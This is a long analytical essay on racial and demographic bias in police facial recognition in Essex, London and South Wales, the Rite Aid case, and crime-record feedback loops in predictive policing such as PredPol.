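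Essex Police have mixed up these figures in their advice to the public. On their website, they put the likelihood of a false alert at "less than 0.2%" and equate that with fewer than one per 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The 0.2% figure comes from the list of 180,000, and the one in 57,000 figure comes from the list of 1,800.

The force recorded fewer false alerts than the laboratory's estimate predicts. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the detective superintendent who authorises deployments, reports four false alerts in 76 deployments, during which the cameras scanned 2,586,230 faces. At the laboratory's rate, that many scans against a list of 2,000 would produce about 50 false alerts. The website's figure of "more than 108,000" faces for the same deployments is almost certainly wrong, since the cameras scanned 39,401 on a single day in Southend.

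It is hard to know why the force had only four alerts, because the cameras may have counted some people several times, and the crowds and lists in Essex differed from those in the test. The low total is reassuring about the overall risk, but it is too small to show whether one group bears more of that risk.

### Photographs the laboratory did not test

The four false alerts show how a deployed system can fail in ways the laboratory did not examine. Jennings traces the first, in October 2024, to a thumbnail someone had uploaded in place of the original photograph. The other three came within nine days in August 2025. One involved a 1.9-kilobyte image, which the system should have rejected. Another involved a reasonable-quality image and a score of 55.19, barely over the threshold.

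The last was a picture of a missing child in profile, and the software gave the match a score of 75.46. In the laboratory, no false alert scored above 61. Even a threshold of 70, the highest for which the laboratory plotted recognition rates, would not have prevented this alert.

The laboratory used custody images for its list and photographed its participants face-on in even light. A police force looking for a missing child has to use whatever picture it or the family already has. The model may handle profiles badly, but the laboratory could not have discovered that from the photographs it used.

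Essex Police blame all four errors on poor-quality images. That explanation fits the first two, but the picture of the child was 216 kilobytes, more than twice the recommended 100. After the August errors, the force and Corsight set a minimum width of 100 pixels for faces on the watchlist. This should keep out thumbnails, but it would not exclude a sharp photograph taken from the side.

### The trial in Chelmsford

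The criminologists Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, of the University of Cambridge, tested the software in February 2025 during live deployments. They had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 50.7% of the people on the list, Biometric Update reports. In the laboratory, it recognised 89% at the same threshold.

The software was also more likely to recognise men than women, and Black participants than white ones. According to the force's summary of the study, the racial gap was about ten more correct identifications per 100 people. Bland, quoted by Wilding and Booth, explains that offenders who pass the cameras are more likely to be identified if they are Black. The same gap would help the police find a missing Black person, but most people on a typical list presumably don't want to be identified.

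False alerts were very rare in Chelmsford, too. Essex Police concluded that there was no disparity in them, and say that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. According to Wilding and Booth, however, the Cambridge report notes that four of the six people whom the software misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample, and calls this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, four or more out of six would be Black about 3.8% of the time. Six people are too few to settle whether a disparity exists, but the result hardly supports a claim that there is none.

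### Why the two tests may differ

The conditions probably explain much of the difference between 89% and 50.7%. The laboratory's video was shot on bright summer days. The participants had agreed not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and their reference photographs were taken the same day. Even so, the recognition rate varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, slightly more than it varied between demographic groups.

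An earlier check by the force supports the lower figure. After the false alert in Southend, staff replayed the day's footage with the threshold at 40 instead of 55. The software flagged nine people, including the five it had flagged on the day. The other four looked like people on the list, though staff could not be certain. If they were on the list, the software had recognised four listed people at 55 and missed at least four others.

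The two tests' results on race differ less than their significance levels suggest. In the laboratory, the software recognised 90.8% of Black participants and 87.6% of white participants, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gaps in percentage points tend to shrink when nearly everyone is recognised, so the odds of recognition (the chance of a hit divided by the chance of a miss) are a better comparison. These odds were about 1.4 times as high for Black participants as for white participants in the laboratory. If the rates in Chelmsford were, say, 58% for Black participants and 48% for white participants, the ratio there was about 1.5. Only the Chelmsford result was statistically significant, but both results are compatible with much the same bias.

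The day of filming may account for part of the gap the laboratory measured. More Black participants attended on the day at Piccadilly Circus, when the software did best for the group as a whole. A future test could avoid this by bringing the same mix of people to every location.

Neither test would settle whether a system is biased in another place or season. The Cambridge researchers cautioned that other systems and conditions could give different results, according to a Sky News report in Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*.

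### The pause and the restart

Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition on 26 August 2025. The public learned of this in March 2026 from an audit by the data protection regulator, the ICO, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The force told reporters it had paused because the Cambridge study indicated potential bias. In its equality assessment, it also cited the run of false alerts in August.

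By November the force had both sets of results. It consulted an independent ethics committee, which told it not to ignore either study and suggested bringing the two research teams together to work out why their results differed (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025). That was good advice, because the studies had conflicting implications for the threshold. The Cambridge researchers thought the force could safely lower it to recognise more people, but the laboratory had found significant differences in false alerts at a threshold of 50.

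The force also asked Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, to interpret the laboratory's results. He advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the software would miss more offenders. Moving to 51 would raise correct identifications by 1.7 percentage points and false alarms by 0.23, but Taylor thought the change was not necessarily worthwhile.

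The second of those numbers matches the laboratory's results for 180,000 images. On a list of 2,000, the increase would be about 0.0026 percentage points, or one extra false alert per 39,000 scans, so a lower threshold would add far fewer false alerts for Essex than the advice implies. The disparity at a threshold of 50 is still a reason for caution, and the force stayed at 55.

The force has since resumed deployments, and in June 2026 it advertised four in Southend and one in Clacton. Corsight told the force that it had reduced the disparity in correct identifications. But the force says the laboratory did its testing in May 2025, and Corsight's changes seem to have come later. The published results may therefore come from an older version of the software than the one now on the vans.

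The force had relied on the wrong test before. In 2025 it said it would use a threshold of at least 0.6 because false positive rates were equitable across groups at that level. Computer Weekly reported that this figure came from the laboratory's 2023 test of NeoFace, not from a test of Corsight's software. Similarity scores have no common scale, so a result at 0.6 on one algorithm does not show how another performs at 0.6. The 2026 equality assessment acknowledges that each threshold is specific to its software.

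The same assessment still presents figures that Corsight attributes to NIST, and describes the software's gap between groups as the lowest of any algorithm tested. According to Computer Weekly, NIST has no information that supports those figures or the ranking. Even if the figures are accurate, the assessment makes the gap look small by reporting it as a difference of 6 in 10,000 comparisons. The highest rate, for Black women, is more than twice the lowest, for white women.

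### The missing watchlist figures

Neither accuracy test measured the effect of the watchlists that Essex Police use in practice, and the force does not routinely record their demographic makeup. The force says it chooses entries without reference to protected characteristics such as race. That is a reason to expect no deliberate selection by race, but a list compiled this way can still have a very uneven ethnic makeup.

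The Cambridge report also covers a study of who appears on the watchlists, which provides evidence that the laboratory's test lacks. But in its published interpretation of the research, the force discusses only the accuracy results.

Essex Police now plan to review alerts and arrests every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. Such a review cannot identify the source of a disparity without the same information about the people on the list. Suppose that 20% of the listed people who pass the cameras are Black, and that the software recognises 58% of them and 48% of the others. Black people would then account for about 23% of correct alerts. Software that recognised both groups at the same rate would give the same figure if 23% of the listed people who passed were Black. The force would need to change the software in the first case and examine how it compiles its lists in the second.

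The force reports no disparity in interventions or arrests after alerts in its past deployments. This is useful evidence about how officers behave, but the review covers only what happens after an alert, so it cannot detect bias in the model or the list.

### Ten false alerts in London

The Metropolitan Police faces the same problem on a larger scale. Its use of live facial recognition led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its report *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC reports that the system wrongly flagged ten people in that period, four of whom officers did not stop. Eight of the ten were Black, an imbalance the force said was not statistically significant.

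Whether that is right depends on how many of the ten one would expect to be Black if the model had no bias. For a given expected share p, the chance of eight or more is

$$P(X \ge 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

| Expected Black share of false alerts | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 13.5% | 0.0004% (about 1 in 260,000) |

The last row uses the Black share of London's population in the 2021 census. By the usual 5% standard, the force's statement holds only if the expected share is at least about 49%. The calculation assumes the ten alerts were independent, but they would not be fully independent if, for example, one misleading photograph on the list had caused several of them.

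The expected Black share of false matches can depend on both the crowd and the list. If the software confused any two people equally often, it would equal the Black share of the people scanned. If the software confused people only within their own group, the list would matter as much as the crowd. Treating everyone who is not Black as a single group, a crowd that was 40% Black and a list that was 60% Black would give an expected share of 50%. With a crowd that matched London's population, the list would have to be 86.5% Black to give the same result.

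Eight out of ten would therefore be unsurprising if the force mostly parked its vans in areas with large Black populations and the people on its list were disproportionately Black, but it would be strong evidence of model bias if neither were true. London Assembly member Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the police use the technology disproportionately against Black people. If so, the eight false alerts are weaker evidence of model bias, but there is more reason to question where the police send the vans and whom they put on the list.

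The Metropolitan Police could work out much of the list's makeup from their existing records. The force records the ethnicity that people in custody report, which is how the laboratory assembled 30,000 custody images for each of six groups. Describing the crowd would take more work because the software deletes unmatched faces immediately, which protects the privacy of passers-by but leaves no record of who they were. Someone would have to stand beside the van and count a sample of them.

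## What if the disparity lies in who is searched, and where?

Cameras on a van scan whoever walks past, but an officer using a phone chooses whom to photograph, so a disparity can arise before any software runs. South Wales Police officers do this with an app, a method known as *operator-initiated facial recognition*. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) repeats figures that the Guardian published in November. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of the people officers chose to scan in 2025, but about 7% of the area's population and 11% of the people arrested there.

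Officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children that year, including two children under 10. If the 24% covers all 271, about 65 of them were from ethnic minorities. More than half of the scans were of people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. The next most common reason was a belief that the person might harm themselves or someone else. About one scan in ten was for a suspected missing person, and about once a fortnight officers used the app to identify someone who had died. When the app produced a match, 48% of cases ended in an arrest and a third in no further action.

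The force accepted that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and said it would continue to review its approach. It also pointed out that the number of searches is small, the technology is new and each scan depends on the circumstances the officer faces. The small number doesn't explain the gap. With 271 people, chance could easily shift the share by about five percentage points either way, but even the lower figure would be well above 11%.

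### Why a perfect matcher would not help

Under South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Policy document for the overt use of Operator Initiated Facial Recognition (OIFR)* (2024), an officer should first try to identify the person by less intrusive means, such as asking for a name. If that fails and the officer has grounds for a scan, they turn on their body-worn camera and record the reason, the location and their own judgement of the person's ethnicity. They then take the photograph. The app compares it with the two forces' custody photographs and pictures of missing people, and returns up to six faces that score above 0.66. The officer decides whether any of them is the right person.

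If the software never made a mistake, it would match every scanned person who was in the database and nobody else, which would spare some people a wrongful arrest. Ethnic minority people would still make up 24% of those scanned, because officers had already chosen whom to scan. If the software made mistakes but had the same false match rate for every group, ethnic minority people would also receive roughly 24% of the false matches.

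The policy's passage on disproportionality cites the National Physical Laboratory's test of the algorithm. That test is useful evidence about the algorithm, but not about whom officers decide to photograph.

### Four times as likely as whom?

The Guardian described ethnic minority people as four times more likely than white people to be chosen for a scan. To get this figure, let *s* be the group's share of scans and *b* its share of the benchmark, the population used for comparison. The ratio between the two groups' scan rates is

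$$R = \frac{s/b}{(1-s)/(1-b)}$$

With residents as the benchmark, the ratio is (0.24/0.07) ÷ (0.76/0.93), or about 4.2. With arrests, it is (0.24/0.11) ÷ (0.76/0.89), or about 2.6. The last row of the table is hypothetical. It uses the ethnic minority share of Cardiff's population in the 2021 census to show what the ratio would be if every scan had taken place there.

| Benchmark | Ethnic minority share | Ratio of scan rates |
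|---|---|---|
| Residents of the force's area | 7% | 4.2 |
| People arrested in the area | 11% | 2.6 |
| Residents of Cardiff, if all scans took place there | 21% | 1.2 |

The same 271 scans therefore look like a severe disparity or a slight one, depending on the comparison.

Arrests may carry the bias being tested for, even though they seem the natural benchmark for a tool that officers use mostly on suspects. By these figures, ethnic minority people in South Wales are about 1.6 times as likely as white people to be arrested. Multiplying that by the disparity of 2.6 measured against arrests gives the 4.2 measured against residents. Using the arrest benchmark excludes the factor of 1.6, which is reasonable if it reflects real differences in offending. If it reflects officers arresting ethnic minority people too readily, the benchmark hides part of the problem.

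A benchmark of known offenders has the same weakness, because people become known offenders through police work. Neither comparison makes sense for missing or dead people, or for the two youngest children, who are under 10, the age of criminal responsibility in Wales.

Residents are also a poor benchmark because officers don't meet a random sample of them. A patrol in central Cardiff on a Saturday night meets students, visitors and people from the valleys, and hardly any of the region's pensioners. The best simple improvement would be to compare each scan with the people present at that place and time. The app records the location of every search, so the force could at least find out how many scans took place in Cardiff. It would then need someone to count the people on the street, as for the London vans.

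Even a perfect street count would include many people whom no officer had reason to identify. The relevant population under the policy is people whom an officer had grounds to identify and could not identify in any other way, and that group could well differ from the people on the street. The policy mentions a possible imbalance towards people who may not understand a request for their details, such as foreign nationals, children and people with learning difficulties.

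But this benchmark can also be biased. If an officer believes a white man who gives his name and doubts an Asian man who does the same, only the Asian man counts as someone the officer could not identify. A comparison restricted to such people would not reveal this bias.

No published figures describe this population. The app records searches that officers abandon, but not encounters where they never open it. Supervisors who review scans one at a time could find each one justified and still miss a disparity, if officers let white people in the same position go unscanned. A reviewer would have to look at the encounters without scans too, perhaps through a sample of body-worn video. The Metropolitan Police could plan for this now. According to Big Brother Watch (2026), the campaign group that obtained the South Wales data, 100 of the force's officers began trialling handheld scans in November.

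The categories also have to match. In South Wales, officers record the ethnicity they perceive, but in the census people describe their own. Big Brother Watch says the scans fell on "black and Asian people", while Bot Mutiny refers to ethnic minorities, a wider group. If the scans included people of mixed heritage and the 7% left them out, the ratio would be too high.

Differences between how police and the census classify people can distort scan rates more for small groups. Queen Mary University of London's *Arabic people nearly 50 times more likely to be stopped and scanned* reports on police use of mobile fingerprint scanners between March 2019 and June 2020. Relative to population, police scanned 14 Black people and 14 Asian people for every White North European person. "White North European" is a police description of appearance, and the census has no such category. Mismatched labels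 are unlikely to account for a ratio of 14. The ratio of nearly 50 for Arabic people is less reliable, because the population is so small that the rate can change greatly if officers describe a few people as Arabic who would describe themselves differently.

Researchers sometimes avoid benchmarks altogether by looking at how often searches succeed, although these hit rates have problems of their own.

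### Where London puts its cameras

With live facial recognition, the police choose a place instead of a person. Garbett counted 443 deployments by the Metropolitan Police from 2020 to 2025, of which 263 (59%) were in wards with a smaller share of white residents than the London average. In 2025 alone, 145 of 231 deployments (63%) were in such wards. Garbett, who wants the force to stop using the technology, infers that "there certainly seems to be bias" in the decisions about where and when to deploy it.

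The inference needs a benchmark too. If half of London's wards were below the average, choosing wards at random would put about 222 deployments in those wards, 41 fewer than the actual number. The excess is real but not huge. The count also doesn't distinguish a ward just below the average from one far below it, or a quiet deployment from a busy one. The force publishes an estimate of the faces scanned at each deployment, so an analyst could weight the wards by that estimate.

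Garbett's borough figures show that the resident population can be a misleading denominator. Westminster had 75 deployments, or 37 per 100,000 residents, compared with rates of 14 in Croydon and 0.3 in Barnet. But Westminster contains much of the West End, where commuters, shoppers and tourists make up a large part of the crowd, so the ethnic makeup of the borough's residents is a poor guide to that of the people who walk past a van in Oxford Street.

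The police justify most locations by crime. Their policy defines a hotspot as an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command unit. Officers can identify hotspots from crime data, intelligence or "operational experience as to future criminality". Members of the force told Garbett that arrests made with the cameras don't count towards an area's crime rate. If so, the arrests from one deployment can't by themselves justify the next, though crime records can be skewed in other ways.

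The hotspot rule only limits where the vans can go within each command unit, so it doesn't explain why some units have more deployments than others. Each unit covers a few boroughs, and because hotspots are ranked locally, even a safe unit has them. The unit that covers Westminster, Kensington and Chelsea, and Hammersmith and Fulham had 97 deployments, while the one that covers Barnet, Brent and Harrow had 17. Crime may well justify that difference.

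A fairer test of the force's choices would check whether, among all the places that met the hotspot definition, those with fewer white residents were more likely to get a van. If they were, the force would have to explain what else guided its choice; otherwise, the disparity would come from the distribution of recorded crime. Garbett's figures can't be used for this test because they cover only the places the force chose.

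Fixed cameras make the choice of place matter more, since the same residents may pass them every day. The force mounted some on street furniture in Croydon for a six-month pilot and plans to install more in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras and that police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. These arrests don't show that Croydon has more wanted people than places without cameras.

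### Rite Aid: three faults at once

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020 the company had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting and other offences. After an alert, staff might follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police. In one case staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

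The complaint describes faults in the choice of stores, in the list and in the matching. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest ethnic group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Rite Aid told staff to add as many people to the list as possible, and many of the pictures were poor-quality images from security cameras and employees' phones. The company did not test the software's accuracy before using it or track how often its alerts were wrong. The Commission alleged that false alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

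The evidence isolates the choice of stores well. Those percentages imply that a store in an area where white people were not the largest group was about six times as likely to have the system:

$$\frac{0.60/0.20}{0.40/0.80} = 6$$

Calculating this figure requires no knowledge of the software, and a perfect matcher would not change it. The figure doesn't show why Rite Aid chose those stores. Comparing theft rates across all its stores would help explain the choice, as long as staff recorded thefts equally well everywhere.

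The complaint also leaves little doubt that the system made gross errors. Over five days, a single entry on the list set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle, and one person can't have visited them all. But this doesn't show whether the photograph or the matching software caused the errors. A blurred photograph may resemble thousands of people, and better software might have rejected it. A tester could replace the photograph with a good one of the same person and run the same customers' faces through the same software. If the false alerts stopped, the photograph was to blame, at least in the sense that replacing it was enough to fix the problem.

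The higher rate of false alerts in Black and Asian areas is the hardest part to explain. The software may have been worse at telling Black and Asian faces apart. The list may have contained more people who resembled the customers in those stores, or the stores may have supplied worse photographs. The comparison is between neighbourhoods, so it doesn't show the ethnicity of the customers who were wrongly flagged. No court tested any of this, because Rite Aid settled. The company disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance in its stores.

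### Searches that nobody counts

British police have similar trouble with the pictures they submit in retrospective searches. The inspectorate for England and Wales examined these searches because the National Physical Laboratory had found bias in the algorithm. According to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, and the government later asked the inspectors to check whether it had affected anyone.

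In their November 2026 report, the inspectors confirmed the bias and found the blurred and multi-face pictures mentioned earlier. Bot Mutiny reports that in a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action as a result.

Poor pictures reduce accuracy for everyone, but they create a disparity only if they are more common for one group or reduce its accuracy more. The published findings don't break down the unsuitable pictures by ethnicity, so we can't tell from them whether these pictures added to the algorithm's bias or only to its errors. An auditor could check this by grading a sample of the pictures for quality without knowing what the software had returned, then comparing the grades between groups.

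Checking this would require a record of the searches. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said in response to the report that police are not logging their use of the technology. If so, nobody could say what share of the retrospective searches concerned each group. That is a worse position than with the phone scans in South Wales, where the dispute is about the benchmark.

### Who, where and whether the software is biased

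Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took South Wales Police to court after live facial recognition cameras scanned him while he was shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. He lost in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020. Its judgment, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, dealt separately with the watchlist, the camera locations and the software.

The court found that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The list could include people who were merely of possible interest for intelligence purposes, which might mean almost anyone, and the rules didn't set proper criteria for choosing a location. The interference with Bridges's privacy was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as human rights law requires. The court faulted the rules for doing too little to prevent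 unfair choices, and its finding didn't depend on evidence that officers had made any.

The court also ruled that the force had breached its equality duty, because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable, but they held that this didn't relieve the police of their duty to check. They did not find that the software was biased, and they rejected Bridges's separate argument that the use of the cameras had been disproportionate.

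One part of the evidence had the benchmark problem. A police officer had reviewed the system's correct and false alerts by sex and ethnicity and saw no sign of bias. The court pointed out that he didn't know the makeup of everyone the cameras had scanned, since the system deletes nearly all of those faces almost at once. Without that information, nobody could tell from the alerts whether the software treated the groups alike. A separate test with volunteers was the sensible way to find out.

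The force resumed live facial recognition in April 2023, after the laboratory had run such a test. ITV's *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reports that the force took the results to confirm that its use of the technology was not biased. The results don't support so broad a conclusion, because the test addressed only the court's complaint about the software. Resolving the complaints about the list and the location required better rules, and no accuracy test could show whether officers applied those rules evenly.

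The Metropolitan Police now have written criteria for both, but Garbett doubts that they restrict the force much. The force said in 2023 that it drew up each watchlist for the purpose and location of the deployment. Yet nearly every list has been longer than the one before, which suggests to Garbett that officers keep adding names to a standard list. At one deployment in July 2024, the list had almost 50 entries for every face the cameras scanned. That ratio doesn't suggest a careful guess about who would be there, although a list of wanted people can reasonably be longer than the crowd, since most of them will be elsewhere.

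The government announced new legislation on 4 November 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent watchdog. According to Bot Mutiny, the watchdog could stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology.

Another legal challenge concerns the Metropolitan Police. In February 2024 live facial recognition wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson outside London Bridge station. Officers held him for 30 minutes and let him go after he showed them a photograph of his passport. One false alert isn't enough to tell whether the model, the photograph on the watchlist or the length of the watchlist was mainly at fault. His case was due before the High Court in January 2026, Garbett writes. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, warned in a submission to a judicial review of the technology that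 large-scale use can be intrusive and that cameras at protests could discourage people from exercising their rights. By June the force was preparing to install its fixed cameras in the West End.

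## Do biased crime records or biased software drive predictive policing?

The Metropolitan Police use recorded crime to justify most of their camera sites. Predictive policing automates a similar choice. Software ranks places by predicted crime, and officers patrol those at the top of the list. When patrols are uneven, the best evidence points to the records more than the software as the cause. But the software can also turn a small difference in the records into a large difference in patrols.

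### From crime records to a patrol map

Researchers have paid particular attention to PredPol, an American system, because the company published its algorithm. The software divides a city into small boxes and estimates the crime rate in each from the times and places of past incidents. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the rate in box n at time t as

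$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t - t_n^i)}$$

Here μ<sub>n</sub> is the box's background rate. The sum adds a temporary rise after each earlier incident, much like the aftershocks of an earthquake, on the theory that burglars return to places where they have succeeded. Each incident triggers an average of θ further crimes, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary raises the expected rate by 0.03 crimes a day, and half of that rise fades within a week.

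Race is not an input, and two boxes with the same history get the same score. But if two boxes have equal crime and the police record every incident in one and only half in the other, the second will score about half as high on average. This is input-selection bias, although there is little distinction between training data and live inputs here because the software keeps learning from the records it scores.

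### Drug crime in Oakland

To test whether crime records are skewed, a researcher needs a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) built one for illegal drug use in Oakland, California. They took a synthetic population, simulated residents with the same demographics as the real ones, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used drugs.

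Police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents as in the areas outside them. But estimated drug use was spread across the city, roughly in line with population.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square of the map. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, even though estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups.

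The researchers compared the model's input with an independent measure of the same behaviour, which doesn't require access to the code. The input was already badly skewed, so a skewed output is to be expected. The comparison doesn't show how much skew the algorithm added. To find out, a tester could run the same algorithm on the survey-based estimates and see whether the disparity disappears.

The survey is an imperfect measure of drug crime. It is national, so the estimates assume that people in Oakland use drugs about as often as similar people elsewhere. Some users hide their drug use from surveys, although Lum and Isaac reasonably argue that they have more reason to hide it from the police. The estimates also assume that drug crime happens where users live. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for a human rights research group, states this assumption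 openly. If people from all over Oakland bought drugs on a few streets, real drug crime would be more concentrated than the estimates imply. The concentration would have to be extraordinary to explain the whole 200-fold gap, but the survey can't rule out that dealing accounts for part of it.

Critics also objected that PredPol's customers did not use it for drug crime and that Oakland did not use it at all. The Markup (2021) points out that the study involved none of the company's actual predictions. In The Appeal's *Setting the record straight on predictive policing and race*, Lum and Isaac reply that this misses their argument, which is that any algorithm trained on unadjusted police records will reproduce the skew in them. That claim is right, but the size of the skew depends on the crime. Drug possession rarely has a victim who calls the police, so records of it depend heavily on where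 officers look, and the Oakland example may be close to the worst case.

### How patrols feed the records

Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The new incidents went into the next day's records, and the gap in predicted crime rates between the targeted squares and the rest kept growing.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain this loop with an urn model, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send their only officer to the matching district, so nothing is recorded in the other one. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

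Suppose the two districts have equal crime, and the officer finds one incident a day in either. The police start with six records from A and four from B, perhaps because they used to patrol A more. The first few days might go like this:

| Day | Officer goes to | Records from A | Records from B | Chance of patrolling A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 1 | A | 7 | 4 | 64% |
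| 2 | A | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 3 | B | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| 4 | A | 9 | 5 | 64% |

After four days A has almost twice as many records as B, even though the districts are identical. More patrols don't correct the original error. Averaged over many runs, A's share stays at 60%, but in any single run it settles at a level that depends on luck in the early days. This final share follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, so A has about a one in six chance of ending up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

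A real difference in crime between the districts makes the loop worse. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the urn model eventually sends the officer to the second district almost every day. If patrols were proportional to crime, the officer would go there on 52% of days.

Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the incidents officers find. After each discovery, the police draw a second ball and record the incident only if that ball is the other colour. In the example, the chance that the first day adds a record from A is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, and the chance that it adds one from B is 0.4 × 0.6, also 24%. Frequent patrols no longer produce extra records. After 100 new records, about 50 from each district, the totals would be near 56 and 54, and A would get about 51% of the patrols.

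The police could instead keep every incident but give it less weight the more often they patrol the district. Either version works only if officers sometimes patrol every district, because without patrols there are no discoveries to adjust. Sending a few patrols to randomly chosen districts would ensure that.

The researchers tested the correction on Oakland's drug records, using the busiest region, which had 609 past incidents, and a randomly chosen region, which had seven. The busy region had 99% of the two regions' records but 61% of their drug crime, according to the survey-based estimates. The urn model sent every patrol there without the correction, but the share settled at about 61% with it. Filtering PredPol's inputs in the same way also brought its predictions close to the right level, though they remained noisy. Since the filter changed the records and not the software, this is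 good evidence that the records drive the loop.

### How much crime do patrols find?

For most crimes, patrols supply only a small part of the records. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police on the scene make about 6%. PredPol has said that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences. Patrols may also lead to very few arrests. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) mentions a trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to four arrests.

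The urn model can include crimes that residents report. Suppose residents of the two Oakland regions report crime at its true rate, and the police give equal weight to these reports and to the crimes they discover themselves. The busy region would then get 66% of the patrols under Ensign and colleagues' formula, instead of the correct 61%. If discovered crimes made up only 6% of the records, the error would be less than one percentage point.

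The feedback loop is therefore a serious problem for drug crime and probably a minor one for burglary, as long as victims everywhere are equally likely to call the police.

### The Los Angeles trial

The main field evidence in the software's favour comes from Los Angeles. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map marking twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the other days. The officers did not know who or what had picked them. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and the algorithm used reported crimes instead of arrests.

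Brantingham and colleagues, whom Akpinar and colleagues describe as affiliated with PredPol, found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people arrested on algorithm days and analyst days, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the algorithm's boxes in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9%. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise.

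Randomisation makes this a strong test of what the software added. The neighbourhoods and police divisions were the same on software days and analyst days, so a clear difference in arrests would have suggested that the algorithm was the cause. Replacing the analysts with software apparently did not change the ethnic makeup of the people police arrested.

But the trial can't show whether both maps inherited the same bias. The analysts could use all the department's technology and intelligence, which presumably included its crime records. Suppose a map based on actual crime would lead to arrests that were 60% Black or Latino, and any map based on the department's records would raise that share to 75%. The trial would find 75% on both kinds of day, and so no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show whether the arrests themselves were biased.

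The design was also poorly suited to detecting feedback. Any crimes that officers discovered on algorithm days probably went into the same database that the analysts consulted later, so a feedback loop would have affected both kinds of map. A better test would assign whole districts to one method for a year or more and see whether their records diverged.

### Victims don't all call the police

Victims' reports avoid the feedback loop, but they are biased because victims in some districts report less often than in others. Bogotá's chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 residents on whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, 18% of people in the district of Usaquén had been victims, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of those victims reported it. In the district of Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of them reported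 it. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 2.3% of residents in Usaquén and 3.6% in Kennedy were victims who told the police. Police records would therefore show a crime rate over 50% higher in Kennedy, although its residents were more than a quarter less likely to be victims.

Akpinar and colleagues used these rates to simulate six years of crime in the city. They trained a model similar to PredPol's once on all the crimes and once on only the reported ones, and had each version choose 50 hot spots a day. With complete data, the model gave every district about the right number of hot spots, but with only reported crimes, it gave Usaquén a fifth of the hot spots it should have had and Kennedy 26% too many. In one low-reporting district, a place needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as a place in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

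This separates the two sources better than the Oakland study does, because the researchers changed the data and kept the model the same. They then kept the data the same and replaced the model with a simple moving average of past crime counts, and the disparities were much the same. Feedback can't be the cause either, since the simulation had no patrols. However, the crimes were synthetic and came from the same kind of model that the researchers fitted to them, so the model would probably make more mistakes of its own on real crimes.

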